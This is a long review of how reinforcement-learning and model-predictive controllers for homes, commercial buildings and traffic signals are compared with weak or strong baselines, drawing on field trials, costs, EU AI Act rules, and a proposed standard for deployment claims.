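In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues tested both methods in an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana. The 1920s house has 208 square metres of floor area and a heat pump with backup electric resistance heaters. By their count, earlier published RL trials in homes totalled 43 days, and their own RL trial added a month.

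Both controllers planned 24 hours ahead in hourly steps, used the same kind of simple thermal model, and sent the thermostat new temperature settings. Engineers fitted the MPC controller's model by hand and added a separate forecast of heat from sunlight and other sources. The RL controller fitted its model automatically to a month of ordinary heating data. It began by imitating the existing control, then updated its model and priorities every night. The trial therefore compares two ways of setting up a predictive controller as much as it compares RL with MPC in general.

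| | Existing control | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2022 to April 2023 | February to March 2023 | January to February 2025 |
| Usable days | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Desired temperature | 21 degrees | 18 at night, 20 by day | 18 at night, 20 by day |
| Energy saving at equal outdoor temperature | – | 20% | 22% |
| Energy saving after adjusting for indoor temperature | – | 12.7% | 7.3% |
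| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.6% | 9.3% | 14.1% |

To adjust for weather, Mulayim and colleagues drew a curve of daily energy use against outdoor temperature for each controller. They compared the curves between −7 and 5 degrees, where they had data for all three. The comparison gave the headline savings of 22% for RL and 20% for MPC.

The existing control kept the house at a constant 21 degrees, while the two new controllers followed a cooler schedule. An ordinary programmable thermostat could also have followed that schedule, and would have saved energy without learning or prediction. The trial did not include one, so the existing control is a weak baseline for both new controllers.

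Mulayim and colleagues partly corrected for this by also comparing energy use at the same difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, which removes the advantage of keeping the house cooler. RL's saving fell by two thirds, to 7.3%, and MPC's by about a third, to 12.7%. The 95% confidence interval for RL's adjusted saving ran from about −1% to 15%, so the data are consistent with RL saving nothing beyond the effect of lower temperatures.

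MPC also did better on comfort, as measured by a standard index that estimates the percentage of people who would find the conditions uncomfortable. Part of the difference comes from where the temperature was measured. RL's figure falls from 14.1% to 10.1% when the index is calculated from the thermostat's reading instead of the temperature of the air returning to the heat pump. The occupants reported discomfort three times during the RL month, once on the second day, when the controller was still adapting and chose low temperatures.

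MPC probably did better because it had a more accurate model and adjusted its comfort setting every twelve hours, while RL's comfort setting was fixed. During the trial, RL's model came to represent sunshine as cooling the house. Researchers could correct such an error by hand, but that would take some of the engineering time that RL is supposed to save.

One house can't establish which method is better. Mulayim and colleagues describe the work as a case study of two particular controllers, and a different version of either might have reversed the order. The building, heat pump and temperature schedule were the same, but MPC and RL ran in winters two years apart, and the occupants may have cooked, worked at home or opened windows more in one winter than in the other. MPC alternated with the existing control in the same winter, but RL had no baseline days of its own. RL also had few usable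 days, because measurement or outside software failures interrupted it five times, for about a week in total, and the analysis leaves out the affected days.

### The cost of installing a better controller

A saving of 13% or 20% is worthwhile only if the controller costs less than it saves. Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 papers, 13 of which reported or discussed the costs of installing, running and maintaining the new controller. The reported costs are mostly labour. Blum and colleagues spent 239 person-days putting MPC into two floors of an office building in Berkeley, including 79 on building and integrating the model. Equipment can be cheap by comparison. Ham and colleagues spent $975 on hardware for a small commercial building in New York State and estimated that it would pay for itself in 13 months of heating.

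Based on the Indiana trial, Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing sensors in another house would take an engineer about four days for either controller. Setting up MPC would take about five more days and setting up RL about two, for totals of about nine and six days. The estimate leaves out repairs, and each of the five interruptions to the RL trial took between half a day and two days to resolve.

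Neither controller is yet affordable for ordinary homes at that rate. Mulayim and colleagues calculate that a day of an engineer's work could cost over $1,000 in the United States, as much as a typical home would save in several years. A programmable thermostat needs almost none of this work, which is another reason to include one in the comparison.

### A commercial testbed

*Long-term experimental evaluation and comparison of advanced controls for HVAC systems* (2024) also found similar savings for RL and predictive control, in a longer trial that ran for more than five months in a commercial building used as a testbed. A predictive controller built directly from measured data used over 50% less energy than the baseline, and RL used 48% less. A third method, which trains a controller by working backwards through a model of the building, used 30.6% less.

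If the baseline used 100 units of energy, RL used 52 and the predictive controller used slightly less than 50. RL used at least 4% more energy than the predictive controller, a small difference that a change in the weather could easily cause. The predictive controller took minutes to make each decision, whereas RL needed hours of training but then made each decision in milliseconds. Most failures came from communication between software systems, as in the Indiana house.

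The savings call for caution because they are more than three times the duration-weighted average energy saving of 15% that Khabbazi and colleagues found in the more reliable commercial tests. The controllers may have been unusually good, but a wasteful baseline would have produced the same result. The comparison between RL and predictive control is more informative than either saving because both controllers had the same baseline.

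### Cooling plants and other long RL trials

The best-known RL trials in commercial buildings involve large cooling plants. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments at two sites by DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. RL saved about 9% of the energy at a university's chiller plant and about 13% at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

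*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the developers trained the controller beforehand on recorded data because experimenting on a live plant is expensive and unsafe. In operation, the controller screened out some possible actions and chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest. It set targets for the plant's existing controls rather than operating every valve itself.

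The baseline was Trane's own rule-based controller. The researchers ran it and the RL controller on the real plant in live A/B tests and measured the energy each used. The tests lasted 90 days, according to the review by Khabbazi and colleagues. This is much better evidence than a short test with a simulated baseline. Because a specialist company supplied the baseline, it was probably competent by ordinary commercial standards. But the trial didn't include model predictive control (MPC), so an owner can learn from it what RL would save at such a site, but not whether MPC would have saved as much.

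Luo and colleagues say the work builds on earlier experience cooling Google's data centres. People often cite that earlier project as a success for RL, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as confirmed RL without a public primary source showing that the controller used RL rather than predictive control.

The tables in the review by Khabbazi and colleagues include several other RL trials that lasted more than a month.

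| Site | Year of paper | Baseline | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-storey mixed-use building, Nashville | 2022 | Measured | 365 days | 13–14% less energy |
| Two large cooling plants, United States | 2022 | Measured, Trane's rules | 90 days | 9–13% less energy |
| Single-storey office building, Pittsburgh | 2019 | Measured | 78 days | 17% less energy |
| One office in a research building, Dübendorf, Switzerland | 2024 | Simulated | 49 days | Similar energy use, 68% fewer temperature violations |
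| Three-storey school, Granada (RL and MPC) | 2017 | Measured | 43 days | 33% less energy |

The three longest trials found savings between 9% and 17%, well below the 48% in the commercial testbed. The Nashville trial is particularly useful because it ran for a full year, which makes stored heat and unusual weather matter less. These results suggest that RL can save energy over the long term compared with the controllers commercial buildings already have. However, the savings are close to the 15% average in the review's more reliable commercial tests, most of which used MPC, so they are not evidence that RL saves more than a good predictive controller.

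Some field tests have found that RL does not work reliably. *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* compares a deep Q-learning controller with a rule-based one in a building test facility. The learned controller kept the rooms comfortable in some cases but not in others. The researchers then tried a different learning algorithm, which gave better comfort and lower energy use when there were many possible actions, but they tested it only in simulation. That result still needs a field test, because the first controller's problems appeared in the real facility.

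### What a street trial would have to measure

The tests of learned traffic signals described earlier all ran in simulators, so none had a baseline measured on a street. Trials of conventional systems show what measuring one involves. TRL surveyed journeys in three areas to test SCOOT, and the MOVA trial covered 20 sites. A two-week test of a learned controller at a single junction would provide much weaker evidence than either trial.

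Controlling only part of a system could bias a street trial, as it does in a building. If a learned controller cleared its junction faster but the cars just reached the next red light sooner, detectors at the first junction would record less delay even though the drivers arrived no earlier. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure complete journeys through the neighbouring junctions, as TRL did in Coventry.

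Comparing different periods also causes problems in street trials. School holidays, roadworks and rain change the traffic, and the installed plan becomes less effective over the years. Alternating the old and new controllers weekly would spread these effects over both. But drivers and pedestrians would face signals that behave differently each week, and the traffic authority would have to keep both systems working.

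### When the installed controller is real but wasteful

A measured baseline can still be weak. *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control?*, by Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, describes four California field projects that illustrate this. In an office building of about 5,600 square metres, MPC reduced energy costs by 50–60%. The saving was large because the installed system had a fault: it used far too much reheating to keep a minority of the offices comfortable, so it was heating and cooling at the same time. An engineer who found the fault might have removed much of the waste by changing the existing settings.

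At a university campus, MPC managed a chiller plant and a tank holding two million gallons of chilled water. On one day, it cut the chilled-water load by about 80% between five and nine in the evening, when electricity was most expensive. The baseline was manual operation, in which operators ran the chillers continuously and made little use of the tank. A simple timer that filled the tank overnight and emptied it in the evening would have been a better baseline, and it might have achieved much of the same reduction.

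These projects used MPC, but a learned controller at either site would have benefited from the same weak baseline. Pritoni and colleagues list retro-commissioning, which means inspecting and repairing a building's existing controls, as an optional step before installing MPC. This work takes weeks. Researchers who measure the baseline after the repairs can see what the new controller adds. If they use energy data from before the repairs, they attribute the savings from those repairs to the new controller.

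The owner of such a site still gets the whole saving, even if part of it comes from fixing an old mistake, but the same percentage would not predict the saving in a better-run building.

A field trial tests a real building and its installed controller, but the conditions never repeat exactly and each extra baseline takes weeks of testing. Researchers can avoid both problems in a simulator such as BOPTEST, where every controller can face exactly the same weather and occupants and they can add as many strong baselines as they like, but the building is only a model.

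This makes field trials much better at detecting large savings than at ranking good controllers. Suppose a building's daily energy use still varies by 15% after researchers adjust for the weather, and the days are independent of each other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point saving at the usual 5% significance level, they need about nine days with each controller. To detect a 2-point difference, like the one between RL and MPC in the Indiana house, they would need about 880 days with each. In a month, they can show that a new controller beats a wasteful thermostat in one building, but they would need years of testing or many buildings at once to distinguish RL from well-tuned MPC.

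## Why weak baselines persist and what they do to judgements of readiness

Several research groups have tested learned controllers against well-tuned conventional ones, so strong comparisons are possible. Researchers have suggested various reasons why such comparisons are uncommon, but nobody appears to have measured how much each one contributes.

### Why researchers choose weak baselines

One explanation is that machine-learning researchers have little contact with the engineers who run the equipment. The small number of joint papers in the review by Noaeen and colleagues suggests this. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to deploying learned traffic signals, argues that researchers have concentrated on new methods instead of the whole process of getting from data to a working signal. As a result, they often simplify the signals. *Adaptive Traffic Signal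 Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that earlier studies almost universally did so, for example by limiting the number of phases or fixing their order or length. Such simplifications can hide the strengths of an actuated controller.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* tested reinforcement learning against actuated control with optimised timings, and all four of its authors worked in civil engineering. The paper fits this explanation, but one team is not much evidence.

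Closed commercial systems are another obstacle. SCOOT, SCATS and MOVA are products, so researchers need the vendor's software to simulate them faithfully. The best evidence about access comes from buildings. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (Henze, Kircher and Braun, 2024) reports on a 2023 workshop of researchers and companies. Vince Cushing, who runs the building-control company QCoefficient, told the workshop that three large firms each hold about a quarter of the building automation market and are protective of "their" buildings. QCoefficient typically pays about $60,000 for access to a building's temperature settings, which may cost the automation firm only about $10,000 in labour to provide. Such fees affect field trials more than simulations, and the 2021 comparison with MOVA and Surtrac shows that researchers can obtain commercial controllers.

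Developing a model predictive controller (MPC) takes a lot of work. Sturzenegger and colleagues, who installed one on five floors of a Swiss office building, concluded that the savings in operating costs would probably not justify the initial investment in everyday projects. Henze and colleagues believe that Siemens ended its work on MPC for commercial buildings around 2016 and that Johnson Controls dissolved its team around 2019. Few buildings therefore have an MPC that researchers could use as a field baseline. The labour involved is a weaker excuse for leaving out an MPC baseline in simulation, where Liebeskind and colleagues could fit an MPC model in seconds once they had designed it.

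Shared benchmarks can spread one weak baseline through many papers, because it is easiest to compare a new controller with whatever comes in the package. RESCO has no actuated controller, and the controller supplied with BOPTEST has no advance information about changes in the comfort limits. Better packages exist. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions LemgoRL, a 2021 package that reproduces a real junction and the control logic used there. But researchers who want to compare their results with earlier papers still have a reason to use the older packages.

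Publication incentives are the hardest cause to document. McGreivy and Hakim found signs of reporting bias in research on equation solvers, but there is no equivalent study of controllers. Henze and colleagues recommend that neutral third parties measure energy savings because researchers have an interest in publishing attractive results, though this is the judgement of experienced people in the field rather than a measurement. The incentive can lead to weak baselines even when researchers are honest. A researcher whose controller beats a fixed plan by 40% already has a publishable result, and spending several weeks tuning an actuated baseline would probably only reduce that margin.

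### The case for comparing with the installed controller

Many sites have crude control. Wei and colleagues show a signal in central Hangzhou whose cycle length hardly changes during the day, and they note that many junctions have no loop detectors or badly maintained ones. Only about 4 to 5% of American traffic signals are adaptive, according to traffic researcher Aleksandar Stevanovic, quoted in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* The most widely used adaptive systems cost tens of thousands of dollars per junction in 2014. A town with an old fixed plan and a small budget can't afford SCOOT, so a controller that beats the old plan is valuable to it, even if SCOOT would have done better.

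The same argument applies to MPC. If a building's owner can't pay for months of engineering, good rules may be the strongest baseline available.

Learned controllers might also reach junctions that other advanced systems do not. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model for controlling signals, and reports that it works on new road networks without retraining and runs on chips like those in mobile phones. If such a controller can run junctions that would otherwise keep a fixed plan for another twenty years, the fixed plan is the right comparison for the owners of those junctions.

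Early studies also have the more modest aim of checking that a learned controller can run a junction without causing a jam, which makes sense before anyone spends months tuning a rival. Noaeen and colleagues accept a fixed plan as the baseline for this kind of proof of concept. If journals demanded a tuned SCOOT baseline in every first paper, small groups would struggle to publish new ideas, including some that might eventually lead to better controllers than SCOOT.

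### Why a better result may not require learning

These are good reasons to think that a new controller is better than what a site has now. They do not show that the site needs a learned controller, because a simple change to the existing controller might achieve most of the gain.

In the Berkeley office building where Blum and colleagues had installed model predictive control (MPC), it cut the energy use of the rooftop air-conditioning units by about 40% over 31 test days. The laboratory's engineers then programmed simple rules that imitated MPC by adjusting the supply air temperature to the outdoor weather. Henze and colleagues report that these rules achieved much of the saving with far less complexity. They do not give a percentage, and the trial took place in mild autumn weather, which favours this kind of saving. The engineers might also never have found the rules without MPC to copy.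 Filip Jorissen, co-founder of the control company BuilTwins, told the workshop that "the main driver of savings is how bad the original control was". If researchers tested a learned controller in the Berkeley building against the original control alone, they would credit learning with a saving that simple rules can provide.

Google's Green Light project shows how much retiming traffic signals might achieve. Google uses movement data from its Maps app to work out a signal's existing timings and suggest changes, which city engineers can accept or reject. Machine learning helps find the changes, but the signals keep their ordinary controllers and need no new sensors. Google says early data from 70 junctions, most of them without adaptive control, suggest up to 30% fewer stops.

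Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, tested a similar tool in Birmingham, Michigan. It cut the time spent at junctions by up to 20% and the number of stops by up to 30%. Liu puts little weight on these figures, because the town's signals had been running on fixed plans calculated from old traffic counts. "It's all dependent on the baseline you're comparing to," Liu told Scientific American.

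Suppose that retiming a junction costs $4,000 and cuts the average delay from 50 seconds to 42, while a learned controller costs $40,000 and cuts it to 40. Retiming costs $500 for each second saved. The learned controller saves 2 more seconds for an extra $36,000, or $18,000 for each additional second. An owner who knows only that the learned controller beat the old plan by 20% cannot make this calculation.

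The cost argument applies to learned controllers too, since they may need cameras and an accurate training simulator.

The feasibility argument does not justify a weak baseline when a paper claims more than feasibility. *Reducing Traffic Congestion with Reinforcement Learning-Driven Signal Control Systems* (Kalra, Tulpule and Giuliani, 2025) compares a learned controller with static timings in simulation, then describes the approach as a way to deploy such controllers in real time. Alsaqabi calls the Kuwait controller suitable for real-world deployment because it keeps to realistic signal timings and needs no information about future traffic. These properties are useful, but an ordinary actuated signal has them too.

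### What an average gain leaves out

A controller can perform well on average and still be unfit for use. Suppose a learned controller cuts delay by 10% in 99% of hours but triples it in the other 1%. If traffic is the same in every hour, its average delay is 8% lower than the baseline's. Yet it would cause severe jams for about 88 hours a year, perhaps during floods or football matches, when working signals matter most.

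Al Rafi and colleagues tested how learned traffic signals cope with conditions that differ from their training. They trained two kinds of controller in one simulation and ran them in a second one that stood in for the real street. They first matched the two simulations so that a controller performed about equally well in both. Then they introduced one problem at a time on ten road networks with between 1 and 16 signals:

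- Detectors failed at random, with a probability of between 5% and 70% for each lane. In other tests the readings were noisy or covered only a short stretch of road.
- Signal changes took effect 20 to 60 seconds late, as can happen when a countdown precedes each change.
- The signals had to obey the phase rules of real American controllers.
- Drivers behaved as they would in rain or snow, or with heavily loaded vehicles.
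- The city's objective gave weight to emissions, safety or fairness, which the controllers had not trained for.

Each type of problem made the controllers perform worse, and late signal changes did the most harm. Al Rafi and colleagues also tried 18 remedies. The best remedies for late changes predicted the traffic at the start of the new phase and removed most of the loss. No remedy for sensor problems or changes in driving helped on every network. When detectors failed completely, even the best remedy could make a controller perform worse than it would with no remedy. Designers therefore can't assume that a standard method for making controllers robust will work at a particular site. The detailed results for each network come from single runs, so small differences between them are unreliable.

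An average can also hide constraint violations. Some of the American phase rules blocked about 43% of the phase changes that the controllers could make in training. In the test, the signal ignored forbidden requests and kept the current phase, which did relatively little harm to travel times. The average travel time does not show how often the controller requested a forbidden change, which matters a great deal if the equipment that blocks such requests fails. A paper co-written by Guzmán-Gutiérrez describes a related problem called flickering, in which random variations in traffic make a learned signal change phase too early.

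Most studies measure only the delay to cars. Chen and colleagues point out that of the 160 papers Noaeen and colleagues reviewed, one took account of pedestrians and three included vehicles other than private ones. Real signals may have to give pedestrians a head start over turning cars and interrupt the normal sequence for a fire engine. In Manchester, another Green Light city, engineers often ignored Google's suggestions because they had timed signals to favour buses or to keep commuters out of residential streets, so a controller with the least car delay might have been worse for the city.

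Results from a finished controller also leave out the time it took to learn. Route Fifty's *Machine learning could cut delays from traffic lights* (2021) reports a simulated controller that cut delay by up to 19.4% but took about two days to learn which actions reduced congestion. Its designers planned to shorten this period by letting it observe the existing controller first. Kalra and colleagues suggest that learned controllers could keep adapting to live traffic, so drivers would be on the road during some of the learning.

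Finally, someone has to keep the controller running. In Berkeley, a separate program checked each setting before passing it to the air-conditioning units, and alarms warned of network failures and dirty sensors. In a project covering more than 100 homes in Georgia and Alabama, manufacturers occasionally changed their data formats at short notice, so engineers had to keep repairing the connections. Unlike insulation, a remote controller may stop saving energy if the internet connection fails.

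Conventional controllers also fail, so a strong baseline should face the same tests. Chen and colleagues note that loop detectors wear out and that cameras are less accurate at night and in bad weather. Surtrac's designers prepared for such errors by comparing vehicle counts from two detectors on the same approach, which helps reveal when a queue has been underestimated. SCATS has built-in functions for bus priority and emergency vehicles. A fixed plan uses no detectors, so detector faults don't affect it, but it can't respond to a crash. The main results in *Sim2Signal* compare learned controllers with their own performance before each problem, so they don't show whether MOVA or an actuated signal would have performed better.

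The baseline with the best average performance may therefore not be the best one for judging readiness. In Berkeley, the engineers' simple rules probably saved less energy than MPC, but the rules needed no forecasts or remote server. An owner who cares about reliability might prefer them, and a learned controller would then have to match their reliability as well as their energy use.

### Two claims that reached a government database

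If weak baselines inflate perceived readiness, the effect should be visible when results are reported outside the original paper. In January 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation added a simulation from *Multi-hop Upstream Anticipatory Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) to a database of the benefits of transport technology. The entry, *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026), covers 12 junctions on Sheppard Avenue. It reports that simulated vehicles spent a total of 1,878 hours there with the learned controller and about 2,303 with the city's plan. The department gives the reduction as 19%, although these figures give 18.5%.

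The entry's full title includes the word "simulation" and the baseline, so the department did not present the result as a field trial. But the entry omits when the city last updated its plan and how well a retimed plan or an adaptive system would have performed. An official looking for technology to buy could easily attribute the whole 19% to AI.

The second claim concerns a real junction, the Hub in the Californian town of San Anselmo, where three main roads meet. The town put an AI controller in charge of it in August 2025. The controller simulates the traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best of the permitted signal timings. This method is closer to predictive control than to reinforcement learning, but the case shows how details can get lost.

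| Source | Reported improvement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Governing, citing the vendor's initial analysis | Over 30% | Waiting times at peak hours |
| The town's public works director, on KTVU | About 25% | Peak time, roughly 4 to 6 pm |
| U.S. Department of Transportation | About 30% | "Time spent in traffic", with no hours given |

The department's entry, *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), doesn't mention the peak hours or the vendor, Roundabout Technologies, and doesn't describe the previous controller. KTVU, a local television station, says AI replaced "20th century timing clocks". But MTC, the Bay Area's transport planning agency, once organised a conventional retiming of 16 signals in the area, which included a review of their actuated settings, so at least some of those signals probably used detectors.

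The public works director told Governing that the controller saves more than 90 hours a day across 65,000 vehicles, which is about 5 seconds per vehicle. That may well be good value for a system that cost about $30,000, but it sounds much less dramatic than 30%.

Other publicity has been more careful. AlphaGalileo's *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption*, a press release about another learned controller, states that the evidence comes from simulation and that the controller would need calibration with local data, safety checks and tests under real disturbances before use on the street.

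### Many papers and few deployments

Noaeen and colleagues reviewed 160 papers from 30 countries. Yet in 2022, two years after the period they covered, Chen and colleagues knew of no RL traffic signal controller that anyone had deployed. In 2025, Zou and colleagues reported that their language model, trained partly by RL, was managing signals used by more than 55,000 drivers a day, and that it had shortened average queues by more than 5% and halved the operators' workload. They still describe field deployment of RL signals as rare.

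The 5% gain is far below the 40% or more that some simulations report against fixed plans, though the sites and measures differ. A city that expected the simulated gain would be disappointed even though the controller was an improvement.

Safety rules, unreliable communications and old equipment would delay even an excellent controller, so the gap between papers and deployments does not prove that weak baselines misled anyone. MPC in buildings has much better field evidence than learned traffic signals, yet it has not spread widely either.

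Few traffic authorities have installed learned controllers, which may even suggest that weak comparisons did not mislead many of them. In buildings, exaggerated promises seem to have discouraged buyers. According to Henze and colleagues, many building operators have seen vendors promise to "optimise" their systems and fail, so they distrust new offers, including good ones.

Apparently no one has studied whether weak baselines have changed what engineers or officials believe about readiness. The claim that weak baselines inflate those beliefs is therefore an inference from papers that combine weak baselines with claims about deployment, percentages that circulate without a description of the old controller, and the smaller gains that researchers often find against stronger baselines. This evidence suggests that people who read only abstracts and database entries are more likely to overestimate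 readiness than people who buy and run the equipment. Researchers could test for inflation by showing two groups of signal engineers the same learned controller, one with its gain over an old fixed plan and the other with its gain over a tuned actuated signal, and asking each group whether it would approve a street trial.

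## What comparisons a deployment claim should include

Several standards and laws can help engineers decide whether to approve a learned controller. Each covers part of the comparison, such as how to measure a saving or how much risk to accept, but none of those described below requires a well-tuned conventional controller as the baseline.

### Existing rules on safety, building control and energy savings

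The railways have a clear rule for replacing an old system, called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". EN 50126, the European standard for railway reliability and safety, lists it as one of several ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under GAMAB, the total risk from a new system must be no higher than the risk from an equivalent existing one, but a single hazard may get worse. If an old system causes three accidents a decade through human error and one through equipment failure, a replacement that causes one through human error and two through equipment failure would pass.

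Under GAMAB, the safety baseline for a traffic signal would be the installed controller or a similar one elsewhere. That baseline would not help a city determine whether a conventional upgrade could cut delay as much as a learned controller.

For buildings, a good conventional baseline is already published. In 2018, ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, first issued Guideline 36, *High-Performance Sequences of Operation for HVAC Systems*, which contains control rules detailed enough to program directly. In one of them, called trim and respond, the controller lowers a fan's pressure setting in small steps and raises it again when enough rooms need more air. These rules don't use forecasts, so model predictive control may still beat them, but they are a much stronger baseline than a constant setting. Using them would also let researchers tell readers exactly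 what the baseline did.

For measuring savings, many contracts refer to the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP). Its basic equation is

saving = energy before − energy after ± adjustments

Suppose a building used 1,000 megawatt-hours in the year before a new controller was installed and 880 in the year after. If the second winter was colder and would have raised use under the old controller by 50, the saving is 1,050 − 880, or 170 megawatt-hours. The protocol lets engineers measure only the changed equipment, meter the whole building, or simulate the old situation with a calibrated model. In each case the baseline is the building as it was, including any faults in its control.

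ASHRAE's Guideline 14 adds statistical limits. An hourly simulation of the building is acceptable if its average error is within 10% and its typical hourly error is within 30%. In the earlier example of a simulated baseline, a 10% error nearly doubled the apparent saving. For savings measured at the whole-building meter, one option in the guideline allows an uncertainty of up to half the saving at 68% confidence. A reported saving of 10% could then have a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 68% confidence, or nearly 10 points at the more usual 95%, so the true saving might be close to zero.

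Khabbazi and colleagues recommend that new field trials meet the conditions they used to identify reliable ones, and ideally last a month or more. They would also accept a baseline measured in a similar building nearby, and trials that control only a few rooms if researchers account for heat from the neighbouring ones. They published a spreadsheet for authors to fill in and attach to their papers, covering details that affect savings, such as the electricity tariff, insulation and climate, so that reviewers can check that nothing is missing. They had to ask authors for further information about 45 of the 104 papers they reviewed.

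These recommendations concern how researchers measure a baseline, so even a faulty controller like the one in the Californian office could satisfy them.

Two sets of recommendations for scientific papers cover the quality of the baseline itself. REFORMS, a checklist that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024 for research that uses machine learning, has 32 items, one of which is a justification that the baselines are appropriate. McGreivy and Hakim ask for more in their work on equation solvers. Besides applying their two fairness rules, they recommend that authors compare a learned solver with both standard methods and other learned ones, and explain in a separate paragraph or subsection how they chose the baselines. They also recommend that authors who are unsure which conventional method is best consult a specialist and admit any remaining doubt.

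McGreivy and Hakim also found three papers that gave the gain over a weak baseline in the abstract but the result against a stronger baseline only in the main text or an appendix. A rule about baselines therefore has to cover which results go in the abstract as well as which experiments are run.

### The EU AI Act and guidance for operators

The European Union's AI Act will set legal requirements for some learned controllers. It classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on this list, although a separate part of the Act covers AI built into certain regulated products.

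The European Commission issued guidance on these categories in May 2026. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The table gives examples from *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

| Sector | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
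|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly | Traffic analysis that does not directly change traffic management |
| Water | An AI pressure sensor in a pressure monitoring system | – |
| Gas | – | Maintenance predictions for pipelines with independent safety systems |
| Heating | – | Patrol robots in heating plants that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detection of anomalies, to monitor critical functions such as grid stability | Demand forecasts, where other systems handle safety |

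A learned traffic signal therefore appears to be high-risk. The European Commission raises similar concerns about a system that also exchanges data with road users. A malfunction could cause gridlock, delay ambulances or make accidents more likely at busy junctions.

Even so, the same controller could be high-risk in one city and not in another. According to McCann FitzGerald, the rule applies only if the organisation using the AI has been designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The draft also excludes systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost and have no direct protective function, which leaves the status of many learned controllers uncertain. One that adjusts a district heating network to save fuel might be exempt if separate equipment prevents dangerous temperatures. One that switches power lines to prevent overloads probably has a protective function,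 but neither controller is among the Commission's examples.

The draft is broader on AI in regulated products. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that such AI can be a safety component because of its purpose or because its failure would endanger people or property. If authorities applied the second test to infrastructure too, an energy-saving controller could be high-risk even though nobody designed it for safety. The firm adds that human oversight alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class. A tool that suggests signal timings for an engineer to approve, like Google's Green Light, would therefore need grounds for exemption beyond the engineer's approval.

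The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. High-risk systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. Many traffic signals belong to public authorities, so the 2030 date will matter to cities that install learned control before December 2027.

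Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the level of accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The Article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. It does not require a comparison with the installed controller or the best conventional one. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the state of the art in AI, but that would not usually include a well-tuned actuated traffic signal.

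Technical standards could eventually fill this gap, since the law presumes that AI systems meeting the official European standards comply with the corresponding requirements. But only one such standard, on providers' quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The body drafting the standards on accuracy and robustness could still add a rule about baselines.

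Guidance for operators comes closer to recommending a comparison. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines. The agencies advise operators to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before choosing AI, to keep people able to intervene, and to plan for failures. They let operators decide which alternative to test and how carefully to tune it.

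### A proposal for three kinds of claim

The norm below is this reference's own proposal, and no standards body has adopted it. Stronger claims require more evidence under this norm.

| Claim | Required baseline | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: a learned controller can do this job | A simple controller tuned for the test conditions | Simulation is enough |
| Added value: learning improves on conventional control | The best practicable conventional controller, with equal sensors, limits and tuning effort | Tests under varied conditions |
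| Deployment: the controller is ready for this site | The best practicable conventional controller and the installed one | Safety measures as well as averages, a field test and a fallback |

Even a feasibility claim needs a tuned baseline, because tuning a simple controller takes little work and often changes the result. Webster's formula needs only traffic counts, yet a plan based on it slightly outperformed the learned controller on the three junctions in Lisbon. Alsaqabi's Kuwait study meets this requirement, since its queue rule had a tuned setting. The study therefore supports the claim that the learned controller can run that junction in simulation, but not that it is suitable for real-world deployment.

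To claim added value, researchers have to identify the best practicable conventional controller. They can test several candidates on the tuning data and use the best one as the main baseline. They should not choose it on reputation alone, because in *LightSim* the best conventional controller varied by city.

The candidate baselines should also suit the task. Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that experts can write good rules for a building with a constant electricity price but find it much harder under complicated tariffs. Their review contained too few suitable trials to test this. If they are right, Guideline 36 could be a strong baseline when the price is constant, but complicated tariffs would call for MPC.

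To make tuning effort equal, a comparison should give every controller the same maximum budget of computing and engineers' time, and let its designers stop early once further tuning no longer helps. The controllers needn't use the same amount of computing time, because a learned controller may need millions of simulated steps, whereas a fixed plan has only a few settings to choose. The learned controller's budget should include the search for good training settings and any failed training runs.

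The abstract should give the gain over the strongest baseline first. It can then give the gain over a weaker one and briefly say how that controller was configured.

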